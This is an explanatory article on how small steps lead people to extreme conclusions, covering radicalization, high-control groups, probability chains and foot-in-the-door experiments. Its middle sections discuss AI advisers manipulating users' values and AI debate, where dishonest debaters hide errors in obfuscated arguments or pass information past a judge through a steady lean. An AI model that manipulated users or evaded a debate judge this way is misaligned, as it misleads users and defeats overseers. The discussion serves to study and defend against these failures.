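# Step-by-Step Persuasion Toward Extreme Conclusions in Radicalization, Cults and AI Conversation

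## The claim that small steps lead people to extreme conclusions

Stepwise persuasion leads someone through small steps, each of which seems acceptable after the last, to a conclusion or act they would have rejected at the start. Psychologists, officials and former members have used the idea to explain how people end up in terrorist cells or in the closed groups that newspapers call cults. More recently, researchers have asked whether a chatbot could lead people the same way.

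An invented case shows how small steps are supposed to lead someone to an extreme conclusion. Anna is 24 and lives in a town where a chemical plant discharges waste into the river. Over two years she takes seven such steps.

| Rung | What Anna does | Why it seems acceptable by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Signs a petition against the discharge | It costs nothing and she agrees with it |
| 2 | Goes to the weekly meetings of the group behind the petition and gives it a little money | She has already signed, and the people are kind |
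| 3 | Sits down on the plant's access road and ignores a police order to leave | The company never answered the petition |
| 4 | Moves into the group's shared house and drops the friends who mock it | Those friends laughed when she got a fine |
| 5 | Posts the plant manager's home address online | He knows what is in the water |
| 6 | Breaks in at night and wrecks the pumps | Legal methods have failed, and pumps feel nothing |
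| 7 | Sets fire to the manager's house while he sleeps there | He had the pumps repaired within a week |

If the volunteer with the petition had asked Anna to burn a man in his bed, she would have refused and probably called the police. The reason given for rung 7 only looks like a reason to someone who has already done what is on rung 6. Anna was invented to fit this pattern, and it would take evidence to show whether many real people resemble her.

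### Three versions of the claim

At least three different things could be moving Anna upward, and writers often run them together.

In the acts version, small acts lead to larger ones, which the psychologists McCauley and Moskalenko (2008) call the slippery slope in *Mechanisms of Political Radicalization*. They describe entry into a terrorist group as typically slow, with small tests before important missions and many non-violent tasks before anyone hands the recruit a gun or a bomb. They explain this by self-justification. People who have done something at odds with their good opinion of themselves look for reasons why it was all right, and those reasons then cover the next act too. They illustrate this with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which volunteers believed they were giving another person electric shocks that rose 15 volts at a time. A volunteer who refuses to give 315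 volts has to wonder whether it was wrong to give 300. Likewise, Anna can hardly object that wrecking the pumps might frighten the manager's family without admitting that she should not have posted the address. The everyday form that experimenters have studied most is foot-in-the-door, which means getting agreement to a small request to raise the chance of agreement to a larger one later.

In the argument version, a person can reach an extreme conclusion without acting. Anna concedes that the company knows the water is harmful, then that the courts protect the company, then that breaking the law can be right when the law protects a killer, and eventually that a killer has no claim to safety in his own home. Each concession seems a small step from the last. She could make them all in her bedroom, with a book or a chatbot, and then do nothing. Coolsaet reports in *When Do Individuals Radicalize?*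 that McCauley and Moskalenko's later work treats radical opinion and radical action as only weakly related. An experiment that shifts people's opinions therefore doesn't by itself show that they would be more likely to commit arson.

In the attachment version, Anna grows fonder of the people in the house. A view she would have laughed at from a stranger sounds reasonable from someone who cooked her dinner, and disagreeing with it gets harder each month. McCauley and Moskalenko list this separately from the slippery slope, as "the power of love", but the two are hard to distinguish in practice. They illustrate the slippery slope with an Italian militant who recalled no moment of decision, only "a step-by-step evolution". The militant also said that it came about through a relationship with a comrade called Guido and with workmates, which supports the attachment explanation at least as much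 as the one based on small acts.

### What should happen if the claim is true

People who take the gradual route, reaching an endpoint through intermediate steps, should get there more often than people on the direct route, who hear the request for the endpoint at once. The count has to include everyone who started. Suppose four in five people accept each of Anna's rungs, given that they accepted the one before. Then 0.8⁷, or about 21 in 100, reach the fire. If only half accept each rung, the figure is 0.5⁷, which is less than 1 in 100, and the gradual route may do no better than asking strangers outright. In general it wins only when

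p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇ > p(direct),

where each p on the left is the share of people who accept that rung after accepting the previous one, and p(direct) is the share who would accept the last rung cold. A study that interviews only convicted arsonists cannot check this, since it misses everyone who stepped off.

If small steps lead people to extreme conclusions, early steps should also predict later ones. That pattern would be weak evidence for the claim, because people who sit down in the road at a protest already differ from those who go home. Researchers can separate the effect of the step from these existing differences only by randomly assigning who gets the small request first.

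Finally, the claim predicts that most people on the path will not notice they are changing. The best recent testimony comes from a parliamentary inquiry in Victoria, Australia, which spent more than a year collecting evidence on high-control groups. The Parliament of Victoria's *Coercion and harm in high‑control groups* (2026) reports that most people who described their own experience had not seen themselves as being recruited, and that no single step looked extreme in isolation. One psychologist described a group that offered free online courses on meditation and astral projection, and whose controlling side became visible only around the third or fourth course, about six months in.

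This fits the claim, with two reservations. The witnesses volunteered, and they were describing the early stages in hindsight, when they had good reason to see a trap. Also, much of what they describe is concealment. One submission recalls a rule of feeding newcomers the "milk" of the teaching and holding back the "meat" so as not to scare them off. A recruit who never saw the harsher practices has not yet agreed to anything extreme, whereas full stepwise persuasion requires that the person eventually sees the endpoint and accepts it. Some people also become suspicious. Another witness, who had joined a Bible class that met three evenings a week, did so when the organisers said that it mattered more than work or university and that family and friends should not be told what it covered.

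### How researchers express the size of an effect

Showing that the gradual route does better does not establish by how much. An effect size is a standard measure of how much a treatment changes an outcome, and two kinds are common in this literature.

The correlation r runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. Suppose volunteers ask 200 households for a donation, and at half of them, picked at random, they first ask for a signature. If 58 of the 100 households on the gradual route give money and 42 of the 100 on the direct route do, r is 0.16. (When the groups are equal in size and half of all households say yes, r is simply the gap between the two proportions.)

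The measure d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individuals vary. Suppose people rate their support for sabotage from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20. If those who followed an argument in steps average 56 and those who saw only its conclusion average 50, then d is 6/20, or 0.3. If the scores are bell-shaped, about 62% of the first group would score above the second group's average. A related measure, g, corrects d for small samples. When the outcome is yes or no, many studies instead report the gap in percentage points, which is 16 in the donation example.

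Neither measure shows whether effects accumulate. An r of 0.16 for one small request followed by a larger one does not show whether a third or fourth request would add to the effect.

### Rival explanations

Other mechanisms could also explain Anna's story, and most real cases probably involve more than one. *Twelve Mechanisms of Radicalization to Terrorism* (Moskalenko and McCauley, 2026) lists the slippery slope alongside personal grievance, political grievance, love for people who are already radical, and "unfreezing", a social disconnection that opens a person to new ideas and comrades. These mechanisms work on individuals, and others work on groups and whole publics.

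Prior disposition is the most difficult rival explanation for anyone who relies on life histories. Perhaps Anna was always capable of arson, and the petition was just where the group found her. The steps would then sort people without changing them. McCauley and Moskalenko call one such process "condensation". When police crack down on a protest movement, most participants give up, and the few who remain may go underground.

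Social ties can also draw people into a group without any ladder. Unlike in the attachment version, these ties exist before the path begins. If Anna's brother had founded the group, she might have joined at rung 4. Coolsaet recounts that Marc Sageman, a former CIA officer, studied the biographies of 172 al-Qaeda members and found that friendship and kinship often came before any commitment to the cause. McCauley and Moskalenko write that small political groups in Italy and Germany sometimes voted on going underground and then joined the Red Brigades or the Red Army Faction together. The Parliament of Victoria's *Impact of high-control groups revealed* (2025) summarises the Victorian committee's questionnaire, which drew 317 responses, and 38% of respondents said that a friend or family member had brought them in.

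People with a personal grievance may also need little persuading. Andrei Zhelyabov, who helped plan the killing of Tsar Alexander II, had seen police ignore the rape of his aunt, lost his university place over a harmless protest and spent four months in jail for a friendly note to a prisoner. McCauley and Moskalenko caution that the share of terrorists with such histories is only an upper limit on the share that personal grievance explains, since some of them would never have acted without a wider cause to attach their grievance to.

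Coercion becomes plausible from rung 4 onward, because Anna would now lose her home and nearly all her friends if she left. She may go along with rung 5 while privately thinking it wrong. One way to tell is to check what she believes once the pressure is gone.

The last rival explanation is sudden conversion. McCauley and Moskalenko mention Wafa Idriss, the first female Palestinian suicide bomber, who seems to have carried out her attack within two weeks of deciding on it. They thought such leaps were uncommon but said they had not examined the question systematically. In a later survey, Coolsaet agrees that most people move into extremism gradually but gives more weight to the leaps, noting that a number of jihadist plotters, particularly from 2015 onward, went straight from petty crime or ordinary life into a plot. McCauley himself rejects the picture of a staircase, saying in an interview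 in *Not All Terrorists Follow the Same Radicalization Path* that people can skip levels in both directions. So Anna's ladder is best read as a hypothesis about some people, and a person who starts at rung 6 is evidence that it doesn't apply to everyone.

### Disputed words

Radicalization here means change in beliefs, feelings or actions toward support for extreme positions or violence in a conflict between groups. There is no agreed definition. McCauley and Moskalenko's 2008 definition tied the term to justifying violence between groups, while their 2026 definition asks only for increased support for one side of a conflict, which would cover Anna at rung 2. Coolsaet traces the term's use in counterterrorism to a European Commission paper of October 2004, after the Madrid train bombings. Officials there wanted to discuss "root causes" but feared that the phrase would seem to excuse the bombers,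 and they considered "radicalization" more neutral.

A high-control group regulates its members' time, contacts, information and beliefs to an unusual degree. The more common word is "cult", but it has no agreed definition and encourages people to judge a group by how strange its beliefs are. The Victorian committee therefore advised against defining "cult" in law. It proposed asking whether people join knowing what the group is, whether they can voice doubt without punishment, and whether they can leave without losing family, friends, money or safety. Anna's household fails at least the last of these tests.

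Freedom for Faith, a religious advocacy group, warned in its *Victorian Inquiry into Cults* that a loose definition of "cult" or "coercion" would include mainstream faiths, since ordinary churches also ask for total commitment. Judging conduct instead of belief answers part of that objection. But people who leave any close-knit congregation may lose friends, and how much loss is too much is still a matter of judgement.

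"Brainwashing" is contested for a different reason. It suggests that a recruiter overrides the will of a passive victim, so using the word assumes an answer to the question under study. Sageman criticised American officials for assuming after 2001 that some mysterious process of this kind turned naive young people into killers. Sociologists of new religions have also long argued over the word.

### Why people ask this about AI

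Influencing Anna took a house, weekly meetings and many evenings of other people's time. A chatbot can talk to one person in private, at any hour, for months, without tiring. This matters most for the argument version, and to some extent for attachment, since some users come to treat a chatbot as a companion. Its relevance to the acts version is less clear, because a chatbot can't sit beside anyone on an access road, though it can still suggest what to do next.

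Some proposals for making advanced AI safe leave moral questions to people, who would think them through with AI advisers, instead of trying to write correct values into a machine. In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, warned that such advisers could corrupt their users' values even while sincerely trying to help. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data and on inputs chosen to fool them, and Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust. People may judge sensibly only within a limited range of familiar situations, and an adviser that keeps looking for whatever its user finds most compelling could produce moral arguments that are extremely persuasive and wrong.

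Dai thought deliberate manipulation was even harder to stop. An AI system can learn to manipulate by trial and error, because it is easy to check whether the target has been persuaded. There is no comparable test for defending against manipulation, because it is unclear how to tell manipulation from useful information. Since 2020, Dai's running list of ways AI could go badly, *The Main Sources of AI Risk?*, has included persuasion tools that wreck people's collective ability to work out what is true.

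People can use explicit reasoning to catch a bad argument that their gut reaction lets through. Dai accepted that intuition and reasoning check each other, and that confusion when they disagree is a useful warning. But both can err in the same direction, and Dai cited Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as cases where human persuaders had already got past the check. The danger doesn't depend on small steps, since a single argument could be both wrong and irresistible. Small steps would make it worse if each one stayed so close to the last that people noticed nothing wrong, either by intuition or by reasoning.

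## Arguments about when a chain of plausible steps misleads

Someone who checks an argument one step at a time never has to add up the doubts. Suppose an argument has 20 steps, and each has a 95% chance of being right given that the earlier ones are. The chance that all 20 are right is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

By the fourteenth step, a mistake somewhere is more likely than not. A listener who wanted to be 95% sure of the whole chain would need each step to be about 99.7% certain, and few claims in ethics or politics are. (The calculation resembles the one for Anna's ladder, but those numbers were shares of people who accept a step, and these are chances that a step is true.)

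A chain of plausible steps misleads when the listener treats each probable step as certain. She takes step 1 as fact while she considers step 2, does the same with each later step, and reaches step 20 fully confident. Plantinga (2001), in *Rationality and public evidence*, writes that someone who hears that the chance of rain is 0.9 and is thinking straight will believe only that rain is very likely. Someone who believes that it will rain ignores the 0.1 chance that it won't, and in a long chain the listener ignores some doubt at every step.

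People seem to make this kind of mistake even when nobody is trying to fool them. In a 1974 passage reproduced on fs.blog, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman reports that people overestimate the chance that several events will all happen. His explanation is that they start from the probability of one event and stay too close to it.

### Why 36% is a floor

The 36% is the chance that every step is right. A conclusion can still be true when a step fails, because a different argument may support it. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found a mistake in 1890. The theorem was still true, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976.

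If the conclusion C follows from the steps taken together, then

P(C) = P(all steps right) + P(some step wrong) × P(C, if some step is wrong).

With 20 steps at 95% each, P(C) is 0.36 plus 0.64 times the last term. If C would have a 50% chance without the argument, P(C) is about 0.68. If C would have only a 2% chance, P(C) is about 0.37. So the floor of 0.36 is far below the probability of an ordinary conclusion, but close to the probability of an extreme one that has nothing else in its favour.

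Philosophers of religion have argued over this point at length. In his 2000 book *Warranted Christian Belief*, Plantinga criticized Richard Swinburne's historical argument for Christian doctrine. He broke it into six steps (God exists, God would make a revelation, and so on), gave each a probability of around 0.8 or 0.9, and multiplied them to get 0.35. He called this the problem of dwindling probabilities.

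Swinburne (2004), in *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"*, answered that multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one argument leaves out other routes to the same conclusion. He added that steps can support each other. If 90 widgets drawn at random from 100 are all red, it is reasonable to be 90% sure that the other ten are red too, which requires an average confidence of more than 98% that each further widget is red if the ones before it were.

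Timothy and Lydia McGrew raised a different objection in *On the historical argument* (2006). Lydia McGrew restates it in *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men* (2018). Plantinga had treated the probability of the first step, judged before the later evidence came in, as a ceiling on the probability of everything after it. But later evidence can make the earlier steps more probable. In Lydia McGrew's example, a man in Croatia e-mails someone who has never heard of the country. Before the e-mail arrived, the recipient would have thought it unlikely that such a place existed. The e-mail makes it very likely both that Croatia exists and that the man lives there. William Lane Craig, in an answer published by Biola University, reports that Plantinga accepted this analysis and said he had objected only to the way Swinburne first set out the argument.

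Stepwise persuasion may reasonably leave Anna more confident than she began if she reads a new set of water tests at each stage. But if each step rests only on her having agreed to the one before, she gains no new evidence, and the doubts about each step compound.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI risk, warns of the opposite error, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By late March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put Trump's chances at 75%.

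The probabilities were multiplied correctly, but the estimates themselves were wrong. To estimate the probability of stage five, people have to assume that the first four stages have already happened, and they don't revise their expectations enough when the surprise is only hypothetical. They also forget that some stages can be skipped, and they avoid assigning probabilities near 100%. A motivated sceptic can therefore make almost anything look improbable by splitting it into more stages. A persuader, by contrast, benefits from asking the listener to accept one step at a time, so that the listener never multiplies the probabilities.

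### How a step fails unseen

Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain away from a heap leaves a heap. Applying that rule 9,999 times leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap. This is the sorites paradox, and philosophers still disagree about what goes wrong in it. Some think there is a sharp boundary nobody can locate, so exactly one of the steps is false. Others think each step falls very slightly short of the truth and the shortfalls accumulate. If every step were 99.99% right, multiplying them together would give about 37%. On either view, a person who checks the steps one at a time will find nothing to object to.

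Moral arguments often use vague words such as "violence", whose meaning can shift from one step to the next. Anna might agree that knowingly poisoning a river is violence, meaning that it does people serious harm. She might also agree that people may use force against violence, thinking of a man attacking someone with a knife. Together, these claims seem to justify attacking the manager of a polluting plant while he is asleep in bed, but Anna never accepted both claims under a single meaning of the word. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano report the same tactic in debates they ran between people. A dishonest debater would say something ambiguous early on and later claim whichever meaning was convenient. For debates between AI systems, they proposed saving a copy of the debater at each statement so that the opponent could question the copy about what it had meant. A person talking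 to a friend or a chatbot can get part of the benefit by writing down what she takes a key word to mean when she agrees to a claim that uses it.

A qualification can also drop out between steps. Suppose Anna agrees that breaking the law can be right when every legal method has failed and nobody gets hurt. A week later someone reminds her that "we agreed it's right to break the law". Both conditions are missing, though no step in the argument removed them. Treating a 95% likely claim as certain is the same mistake, because it drops the word "probably".

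Selection is harder to catch because every statement may be true. A persuader who can choose among many steps will use the ones that look soundest, so the listener can't rely on how often plausible claims usually turn out to be right. Even a listener who reasons perfectly will go wrong if she mistakes selected facts for a random sample. Barnes and Christiano found that some debaters made only correct claims that together implied something misleading. Opponents had to pick one claim to dispute, so they could not attack the implication. Barnes and Christiano fixed this by letting opponents dispute whether the claims supported the answer.

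Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, prove a related result for a mathematical model of debate. In their model, a debater reports a probability each round, and the judge doesn't penalise small errors. By leaning the same way every round within that tolerance, the debater can pass on information about a side issue and still win, and the total information passed on can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Their partial remedy is to check for a persistent lean across a window of several rounds. The result shows why checking each step alone can miss a steady drift, but it concerns information in a transcript and doesn't show that a human judge would change her mind.

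### Arguments too long to check

Debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue opposite sides of a hard question and narrow the dispute to smaller and smaller claims until a human judge can settle one directly. Barnes and Christiano tested the idea with human debaters and physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which they call an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step contains the error, and there are too many steps to search.

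Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A standard test shows that it has smaller prime factors, although nobody has published them. A dishonest debater who wants to deny this picks a number X and argues that there is no such factor below X and none above X. At least one of those claims is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which could factor the number. They don't think this trick would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is hard and the standard test is easy. Their physics examples worried them more, because the honest arguments were also long and fragile. To favour the honest side, a judge often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single small claim.

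In their recipe for building such an argument, a persuader starts with an answer to defend and finds a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. The persuader argues that the claim holds and that it supports the answer, then repeats the process with another claim. If the answer is wrong and the chances are independent, there is a 31 in 32 chance that at least one of five such claims is false. The persuader doesn't need to know which one, so they could lead someone badly astray without deliberately lying.

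Failing to find a flaw in an argument is good evidence that it is sound only if the listener would probably have noticed a flaw had there been one. Anna probably would not notice a flaw in a 20-step argument about justified force at midnight.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond with a form of debate in which no one has to find the bad step. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, assigns each a probability. The prover must then pick a subclaim and say whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If the prover has hidden an error that neither side can locate, the estimator can counter the argument just by spreading its doubt over the subclaims, because the prover's attempts to show that the estimates are wrong will do no better than guessing.

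The drawback of this protection is that an honest prover can be sure of winning only with a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts. A true conclusion supported only by fragile arguments can therefore lose. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of an argument where someone 90% confident in each subclaim should be perhaps 95% confident in the main claim. This happens when the subclaims are separate pieces of evidence, so the main claim can still hold if a few of them fail. In a comment on the post, Barnes points out that a proof in which every step has to be right would not qualify, and elsewhere in the discussion she says that the protocol does not solve her original examples.

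The work's own history also includes a small example of its subject. An early preprint defined stability with the wrong kind of probability, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the co-authors later found and fixed it.

The same three researchers, with Brown-Cohen, later designed a simpler rule. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, let the opponent win outright by showing that an argument is too sensitive to single errors. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it. If the prover says that two thirds of them do, and the claim is false, then at least a sixth of the 99 papers must be misreported. An opponent who checks one of the supposedly supportive papers at random has at least a one in four chance of catching a false report (1/6 divided by 2/3). If the prover says that exactly 50 of the 99 do, a single misreported paper overturns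 the claim, and the opponent would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. Under the new rule, the prover loses for relying on a margin that thin. Li and colleagues also prove that no debate protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers.

The empirical evidence is thin. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained prover and estimator models on reading-comprehension questions, but the models learned degenerate strategies instead of truthful reasoning. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can learn. But the models had only about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure was due to size.

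For a human listener, the useful part is probably the question about sensitivity, which is what would be left of the conclusion if any one step were wrong. In a chain of 20 necessary steps, a single wrong step leaves the conclusion with no support from the argument.

### The self-torturer

The arguments so far mislead because some step is false, but Warren Quinn's puzzle, first published in 1990 and reprinted as *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994), has no false step. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Each week he may stay where he is or advance one setting for $10,000, but he may never go back. Each advance seems to bring him money for no extra pain. At the end he has $10 million and is in such pain that he would gladly give it all up to return to 0.

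The self-torturer's preferences are circular. He prefers setting 1 to setting 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000 over 999, yet he prefers 0 to 1,000. Under standard theories of rational choice, that is irrational. But as Tenenbaum and Raffman note in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, these preferences seem ordinary, since most people like money and wouldn't endure years of torture for any sum.

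Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy answer that neighbouring settings do differ. Suppose the man tries the settings many times and describes each one. He might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and the next one 96% of the time. That is evidence that the second is slightly worse for him, and these small differences add up. As an invented example, suppose he would pay $20 × n² to be rid of the pain at setting n. Moving from 250 to 251 then adds pain he would pay $10,020 to avoid, but earns him $10,000. He should therefore stop at 250, where he is $1.25 million better off than when he started, even though he would not feel the step to 251. At 500 he has broken even, and at 1,000 he is $10 million worse off.

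Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the man may care only about how he feels now, in which case a statistical difference in how he describes his pain gives him no reason to stop. They also describe a parallel case with no hidden tipping point, in which each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing a cancerous mutation. Every decision to smoke one more is then identical to the last, and a smoker who prefers the next cigarette each time will end up with a risk she would never have chosen. They propose that some aims, such as staying healthy or avoiding a life of pain, are vague projects with no definite point at which a person completes them or fails. Acting well on such an aim depends on the pattern of choices over time, so a person can go wrong overall without any single choice being the mistake.

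Quinn's solution is to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it, even when the next step looks better. He holds that a plan made with accurate foresight still binds later. The self-torturer can make such a plan because each week he can try any setting and compare it directly with 0. A gradual route obscures this comparison between the endpoint and the start.

Anna would find this harder. She cannot try out rung 7 beforehand, and the path changes what she wants. The self-torturer hates setting 1,000 throughout, whereas by rung 6 Anna may not hate the idea of arson. She has no numbered dial, so she would have to define her stopping point by an act ("I will not do anything that could injure someone"). She would also have to keep to it after people she loves had told her that it was a leftover of her old, comfortable life. Trials of protective methods give some evidence on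 whether people can do that.

### Rejecting a conclusion without finding the flaw

A blunter defence is to treat an abhorrent conclusion as evidence that some step in the argument is wrong, even without knowing which.

Someone can reject an argument's premises because its conclusion is implausible, a move philosophers associate with G. E. Moore. He used it against sceptics who argued from plausible premises that nobody can know whether external objects exist. Moore replied that he was more certain that he knew he was holding a pencil than of the sceptics' premises, so it was more reasonable to doubt the premises.

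Suppose Anna is 99.9% sure that it would be wrong to burn the plant manager in his bed. If 20 steps together imply that it would be right, the chance that all 20 are true can be no more than 0.1%. If she is equally confident in each step, given the ones before it, that confidence can be at most about 71%, since 0.71²⁰ is roughly 0.001. She can't consistently be 95% sure of each step and keep her certainty about the conclusion. She has to become less sure of one or the other, and the calculation doesn't determine which. That depends on whether her conviction about arson is better founded than her feeling that the steps are sound.

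In his essay "Epistemic Learned Helplessness", the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gives a reason to distrust the feeling of being convinced. He describes being convinced by Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric reconstruction of ancient history, then by the critics' rebuttals, and then by the replies to those rebuttals. He concluded that, in a field he didn't know, finding an argument convincing was almost no evidence that it was right, and that the sensible policy was to stay with the mainstream view.

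How much a convincing argument should move someone depends on how often false claims get equally convincing ones. Suppose a claim has a 1% chance of being true, and 95% of true claims come with a convincing argument. If only 5% of false claims do, hearing a convincing argument for the claim raises its chance of being true to about 16%. If a skilled advocate can produce one for 90% of false claims, the chance barely rises above 1%. An AI adviser of the kind Wei Dai feared would push that 90% towards 100%.

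Anthropic included a version of the rule in the constitution it published for its AI model Claude in January 2026. The company lists a few acts that Claude must never assist with, such as building weapons capable of mass casualties, and tells Claude to hold firm against seemingly compelling arguments for crossing these lines, including its own. Claude may say that an argument is interesting and that it cannot immediately answer it, and still decline. Anthropic also wants Claude to treat a serious conflict with values most people share, such as opposition to murder and torture, as a strong sign that its reasoning has gone wrong, however valid each step looks. Claude is free to reach unusual conclusions in discussion, but Anthropic asks it to act conventionally.

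### What the rule would have blocked

In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, sent their fellow Quakers a petition against slavery. Its main argument was that people should treat others as they would wish to be treated, whatever their colour. The local meeting found the matter too weighty and referred it to a higher meeting, and the yearly meeting declined to give a judgement. The Philadelphia Yearly Meeting did not forbid its members to own slaves until 1776. In the intervening years, many people thought the conclusion that slaveholders must give up their slaves was outrageous enough to discredit any argument for it.

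Thomas Taylor used the rule openly in 1792, when he answered Mary Wollstonecraft's newly published *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman* with a parody, *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*. He suggested that if her reasoning held for women, it would also hold for dogs and horses, which he considered absurd. Today many people accept some version of both conclusions. The argument for animal welfare has few steps (many animals can suffer, and suffering matters whoever has it), and after two centuries critics still haven't agreed on a flaw in it.

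In these cases, readers were wrong to be confident that the conclusion was abhorrent. Slaveholders had a financial interest in feeling that way, and nearly everyone else had grown up with the feeling. The rule protects whatever a person already believes, including her most recent beliefs. A member of a high-control group can use it to dismiss every argument for leaving. If Anna adopts it at rung 5, it will protect the beliefs she has reached by then.

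The rule has fewer drawbacks if it restricts only actions, not beliefs. A Quaker in 1700 could have kept thinking about the Germantown petition against slavery for years without harming anyone. A ban on killing for a cause would not have stopped anyone from freeing slaves, but it would have forbidden the killing of five pro-slavery settlers by John Brown's party at Pottawatomie Creek, Kansas, in 1856. Brown was right about slavery, but he took several further steps from that belief to the killings.

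But a strong default toward conventional conduct has greater drawbacks than a ban on killing. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 made it a crime to help people escape from slavery, and a citizen who refused to act on radical conclusions would have obeyed it. Alexander accepts a drawback of this kind in his essay. He thinks people who follow arguments wherever they lead are more likely to end up as terrorists or cranks, but are also the ones who discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong.

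## Experiments on small requests followed by large ones

Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested the effect of small requests by randomly choosing who hears one before a larger request. In *Compliance without pressure*, Freedman and Fraser (1966) reported two experiments with residents of Palo Alto, California, and named the foot-in-the-door technique.

### The household inventory and the large sign

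In the telephone experiment, a caller who said he was from a consumers' group rang housewives chosen at random from the directory. He asked some of them a few questions about the soaps they used. Others agreed to answer, but he then told them he was only lining up respondents. He told a third set about the organisation without asking them for anything. Three days later, all these women, and others who had never heard from the organisation, got a much larger request, to let five or six men into their homes for two hours to count and classify their household products.

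| Earlier contact | Share who agreed to the visit |
| --- | --- |
| Request to answer questions about soap, then the questions | 52.8% |
| Request to answer, but no questions | 33.3% |
| Description of the organisation only | 27.8% |
| None | 22.2% |

Familiarity with the caller made little difference, so it can't explain most of the jump to 53%. Freedman and Fraser also included women who refused the small request in that figure, as a fair test of the gradual route requires. According to Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study*, a close reading of the paper, only about two thirds of the women agreed to the soap questions, and nobody who refused them later accepted the visit. So about 79% of those who agreed to the questions must have accepted the visit (0.53 / 0.67 ≈ 0.79). The gradual route's overall rate of 53% was more than double the 22% who agreed when asked directly.

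In the other experiment, researchers went door to door and asked residents either to display a three-inch sign or to sign a petition to California's senators. The cause was either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later, different researchers, who didn't know which request each household had received, asked for permission to put a huge, badly lettered "Drive Carefully" sign in the front yard for seven to ten days. The sign would hide most of the front of the house.

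| Earlier request | Share who agreed to the large sign |
| --- | --- |
| Small safe-driving sign | 76.0% (19 of 25) |
| Safe-driving petition | 47.8% (11 of 23) |
| Small "Keep California Beautiful" sign | 47.6% (10 of 21) |
| "Keep California Beautiful" petition | 47.4% (9 of 19) |
| None | 16.7% (4 of 24) |

The 47.4% figure is the most surprising. These residents had first been asked to do something different, for a different cause, by a different person, yet they were almost three times as likely as the control group to accept the sign. Neither attachment to the requester nor a chain of argument can explain that, so it is good evidence for the acts version of the claim.

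But the groups were small, and the researchers assigned whole blocks of houses to one condition, so some of the differences may be differences between neighbourhoods. The effects were also unusually large, with an r of about 0.32 for the soap questions and 0.59 for the small safe-driving sign. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski (2020), in *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, note that nobody has found effects that large since. They repeated the original procedure in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 it worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. Fewer people complied as the years went by, and a request to let a group of strange men search the cupboards may have become one that hardly anybody accepts.

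### The average effect

Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, pooled the published experiments and found an effect of only r = 0.17, even under the best conditions. That is about the gap between 58% and 42% in the invented donation example. They found that the technique works only when the topic is prosocial, such as a charity, and that the delay between the requests made no difference.

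Beaman and colleagues concluded in 1983 that the foot-in-the-door effect was real but weak, and that nearly half of the studies showed no effect or the opposite one. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, still had to explain experiments in which a small request made people less likely to agree to the large one.

The most recent estimate is somewhat higher. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, found a g of 0.44 (an r of about 0.21) for foot-in-the-door studies with prosocial requests. They left out morally neutral requests, such as market research, so their figure doesn't show how the technique works outside good causes.

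Ferguson and colleagues also analysed 132 effects from experiments in which people first did something bad, or remembered or imagined doing so. This is closer to what Anna does from rung 5 onward. They found no reliable sign that a bad act led to more bad acts. When the experimenters measured good behaviour afterwards, people tended to make up for what they had done (g = 0.27). There was also some evidence that people who had started with a good deed were more likely to do something bad when given the chance (g = 0.25). These results count against a general tendency for bad acts to lead to more bad acts, but remembering a past misdeed before deciding on a donation is not much like taking the next step along a path that one's friends are already on.

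### Why a small yes might lead to a larger one

Freedman and Fraser suggested that someone who does a small favour without pressure comes to see herself as the kind of person who does such things. The psychologist Daryl Bem soon developed the idea into self-perception theory, which holds that people partly infer their own attitudes from their behaviour, just as an outsider would. On this theory, payment should spoil the effect, because the person can tell herself that she agreed for the money.

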